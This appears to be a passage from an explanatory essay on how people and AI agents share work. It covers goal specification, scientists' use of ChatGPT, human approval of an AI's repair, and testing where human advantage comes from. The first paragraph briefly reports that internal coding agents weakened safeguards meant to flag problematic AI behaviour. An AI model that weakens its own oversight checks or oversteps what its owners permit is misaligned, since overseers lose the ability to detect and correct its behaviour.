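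People can also find it hard to tell an AI exactly what they want. If they can state the goal fully at the start, the AI may then do better alone, as the Lunar Lander program did when it received the landing site's coordinates. But people often don't know what they want until they see a first attempt, and they may forget to mention something they take for granted. An agent can complete its task and still do something its owners would have forbidden. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

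Scientists seem to keep control of only some goals. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists usually supplied their own idea when developing a specific research question, but often asked the AI to suggest what to investigate when exploring new directions. They followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task required greater expertise. These findings don't show whether the scientists' involvement improves the science.

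Responsibility is a reason to keep a person in the process, but the person may not improve the decisions. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made only one decision in a long series, but it could prevent a serious mistake if the engineer knows about a risk that the tests don't cover. If the engineer approves every repair, the team does no better than Claude alone, and if the engineer often rejects good repairs, the team does worse.

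To test how much of a person's advantage comes from information, a company could give an agent the same meeting notes, customer requests and past code reviews, then randomly assign tasks to the agent alone or to the agent and the person together. If the person's help no longer improves the results, their advantage probably came from information the company can share. If it still does, the person may know things the company hasn't written down, or may be better at some part of the work.
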